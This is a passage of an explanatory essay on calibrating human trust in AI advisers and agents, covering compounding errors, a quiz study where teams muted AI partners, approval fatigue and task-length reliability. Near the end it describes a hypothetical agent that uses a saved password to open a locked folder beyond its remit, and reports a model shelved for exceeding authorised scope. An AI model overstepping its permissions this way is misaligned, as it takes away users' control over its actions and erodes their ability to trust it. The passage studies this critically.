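In all of these experiments, a person saw the advice before anyone acted on it. An autonomous agent can also carry out its own recommendation. A user who asks an agent to arrange a trip may have to judge a plan, a series of steps, and requests to approve particular actions, such as a payment. If the agent books and pays for the wrong date before she checks, she can no longer avoid the mistake by rejecting the advice.

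A person who approves each step of an agent's task because it is very likely to be right can still be much too confident about the result. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task will contain no errors 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which makes this calculation too pessimistic, but an early mistake can also spoil everything after it.

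Another part of Gor and colleagues' tournaments comes close to this situation. In these rounds, a player or an AI partner could interrupt a question as it was being read and answer for the team. A right answer earned 10 points. An early wrong answer lost the team 5 points and barred it from trying again. Teammates could not review an AI partner's answer first, but they could mute the partner for the rest of the game. A muted partner could still give suggestions in the other rounds, so a team that did not trust it to answer for them could still use its advice.

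Whether to mute the AI partner depends on how well the team could do without it. If the partner answers and is right with probability *p*, the team gains 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average. If the players would otherwise have answered correctly half the time and stayed silent the rest, muting gains 5 points on average, so letting the partner answer is better only if *p* is above 67%. If the players would have been right 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 80%. These figures leave out the bonus questions that follow a right answer. AI partners were right in 70.6% of their interruptions, which is between the two thresholds, so a strong team could be right to mute a partner that a weak team should let answer, even if both teams judge its accuracy equally well.

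Teams muted less when an AI partner had recently been accurate, and more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where AI did worse. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together they obtained 79% of the largest possible gain, that of a policy that knew every question and answer in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points that its AI partners would have earned.

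By the same standard, teams muted too late in 73% of cases. They muted too early in 18% of cases, by nearly ten questions out of 20. The late muting is partly explained by the standard's use of hindsight, since a team needs to see a few mistakes before it can tell a bad partner from an unlucky one. A single embarrassing error could lead a team to mute too early. When the opening clue described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI partner answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

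Many agents ask permission for particular actions, which gives the user finer control than a mute button. Like the forced pauses described earlier, these requests take time, and a long run of harmless ones can also make the user complacent. If an agent makes 200 requests in a week and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user needs 100 minutes to read them all. If only 20 of the actions are hard to undo and the agent asks only about those, she needs ten minutes and has more reason to read each request. This works only if the agent or its designers correctly identify which actions are hard to undo.

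People may also keep approving an agent's requests after they have lost some trust in it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors, and its participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. The review is small, and none of its studies examined requests from an agent. But if the same happens with agents, a developer who surveys users after a failure could conclude that they have become careful when they are still approving almost everything.

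### Task length and authorised scope

An agent's reliability also depends on the length of the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a 50% chance of success, but only about 3 hours for an 80% chance.

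A user who expects the model to succeed 80% of the time is therefore well calibrated for a task that would take her an afternoon, but over-trusts it on one that would take two working days. If she lowers her expectation to 50% for every task, she under-trusts it on the shorter ones, so her trust has to vary with the length of the task. The figures come from METR's own set of tasks and do not give the odds of success on a legal brief or a household budget. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

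The difference affects how she should delegate. Suppose she can catch any failure by checking a finished piece of work. If she hands over a 16-hour job whole, she has about an even chance of finding at the end that it has failed. If she divides it into pieces of about three hours and checks each one, about one piece in five will fail, but she will lose only that piece. Checking five times takes more effort, and some jobs do not divide neatly. Without the checks, dividing the job may not help.

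An agent can also complete its task but exceed its permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate photographs. The agent finds some in a locked folder, opens it with a saved password, and deletes the right files. A test that counts completed tasks would record a success, and so might a user who looks only at the result. A trustworthy agent must therefore stay within the scope the user authorised, as well as be competent at the task.

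In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Users cannot easily discover such a fault themselves. If an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 200, there is a 61% chance that it will not do so in a user's first 100 tasks. By then the agent has a long record of apparent good behaviour, and the user may have stopped reading its requests.
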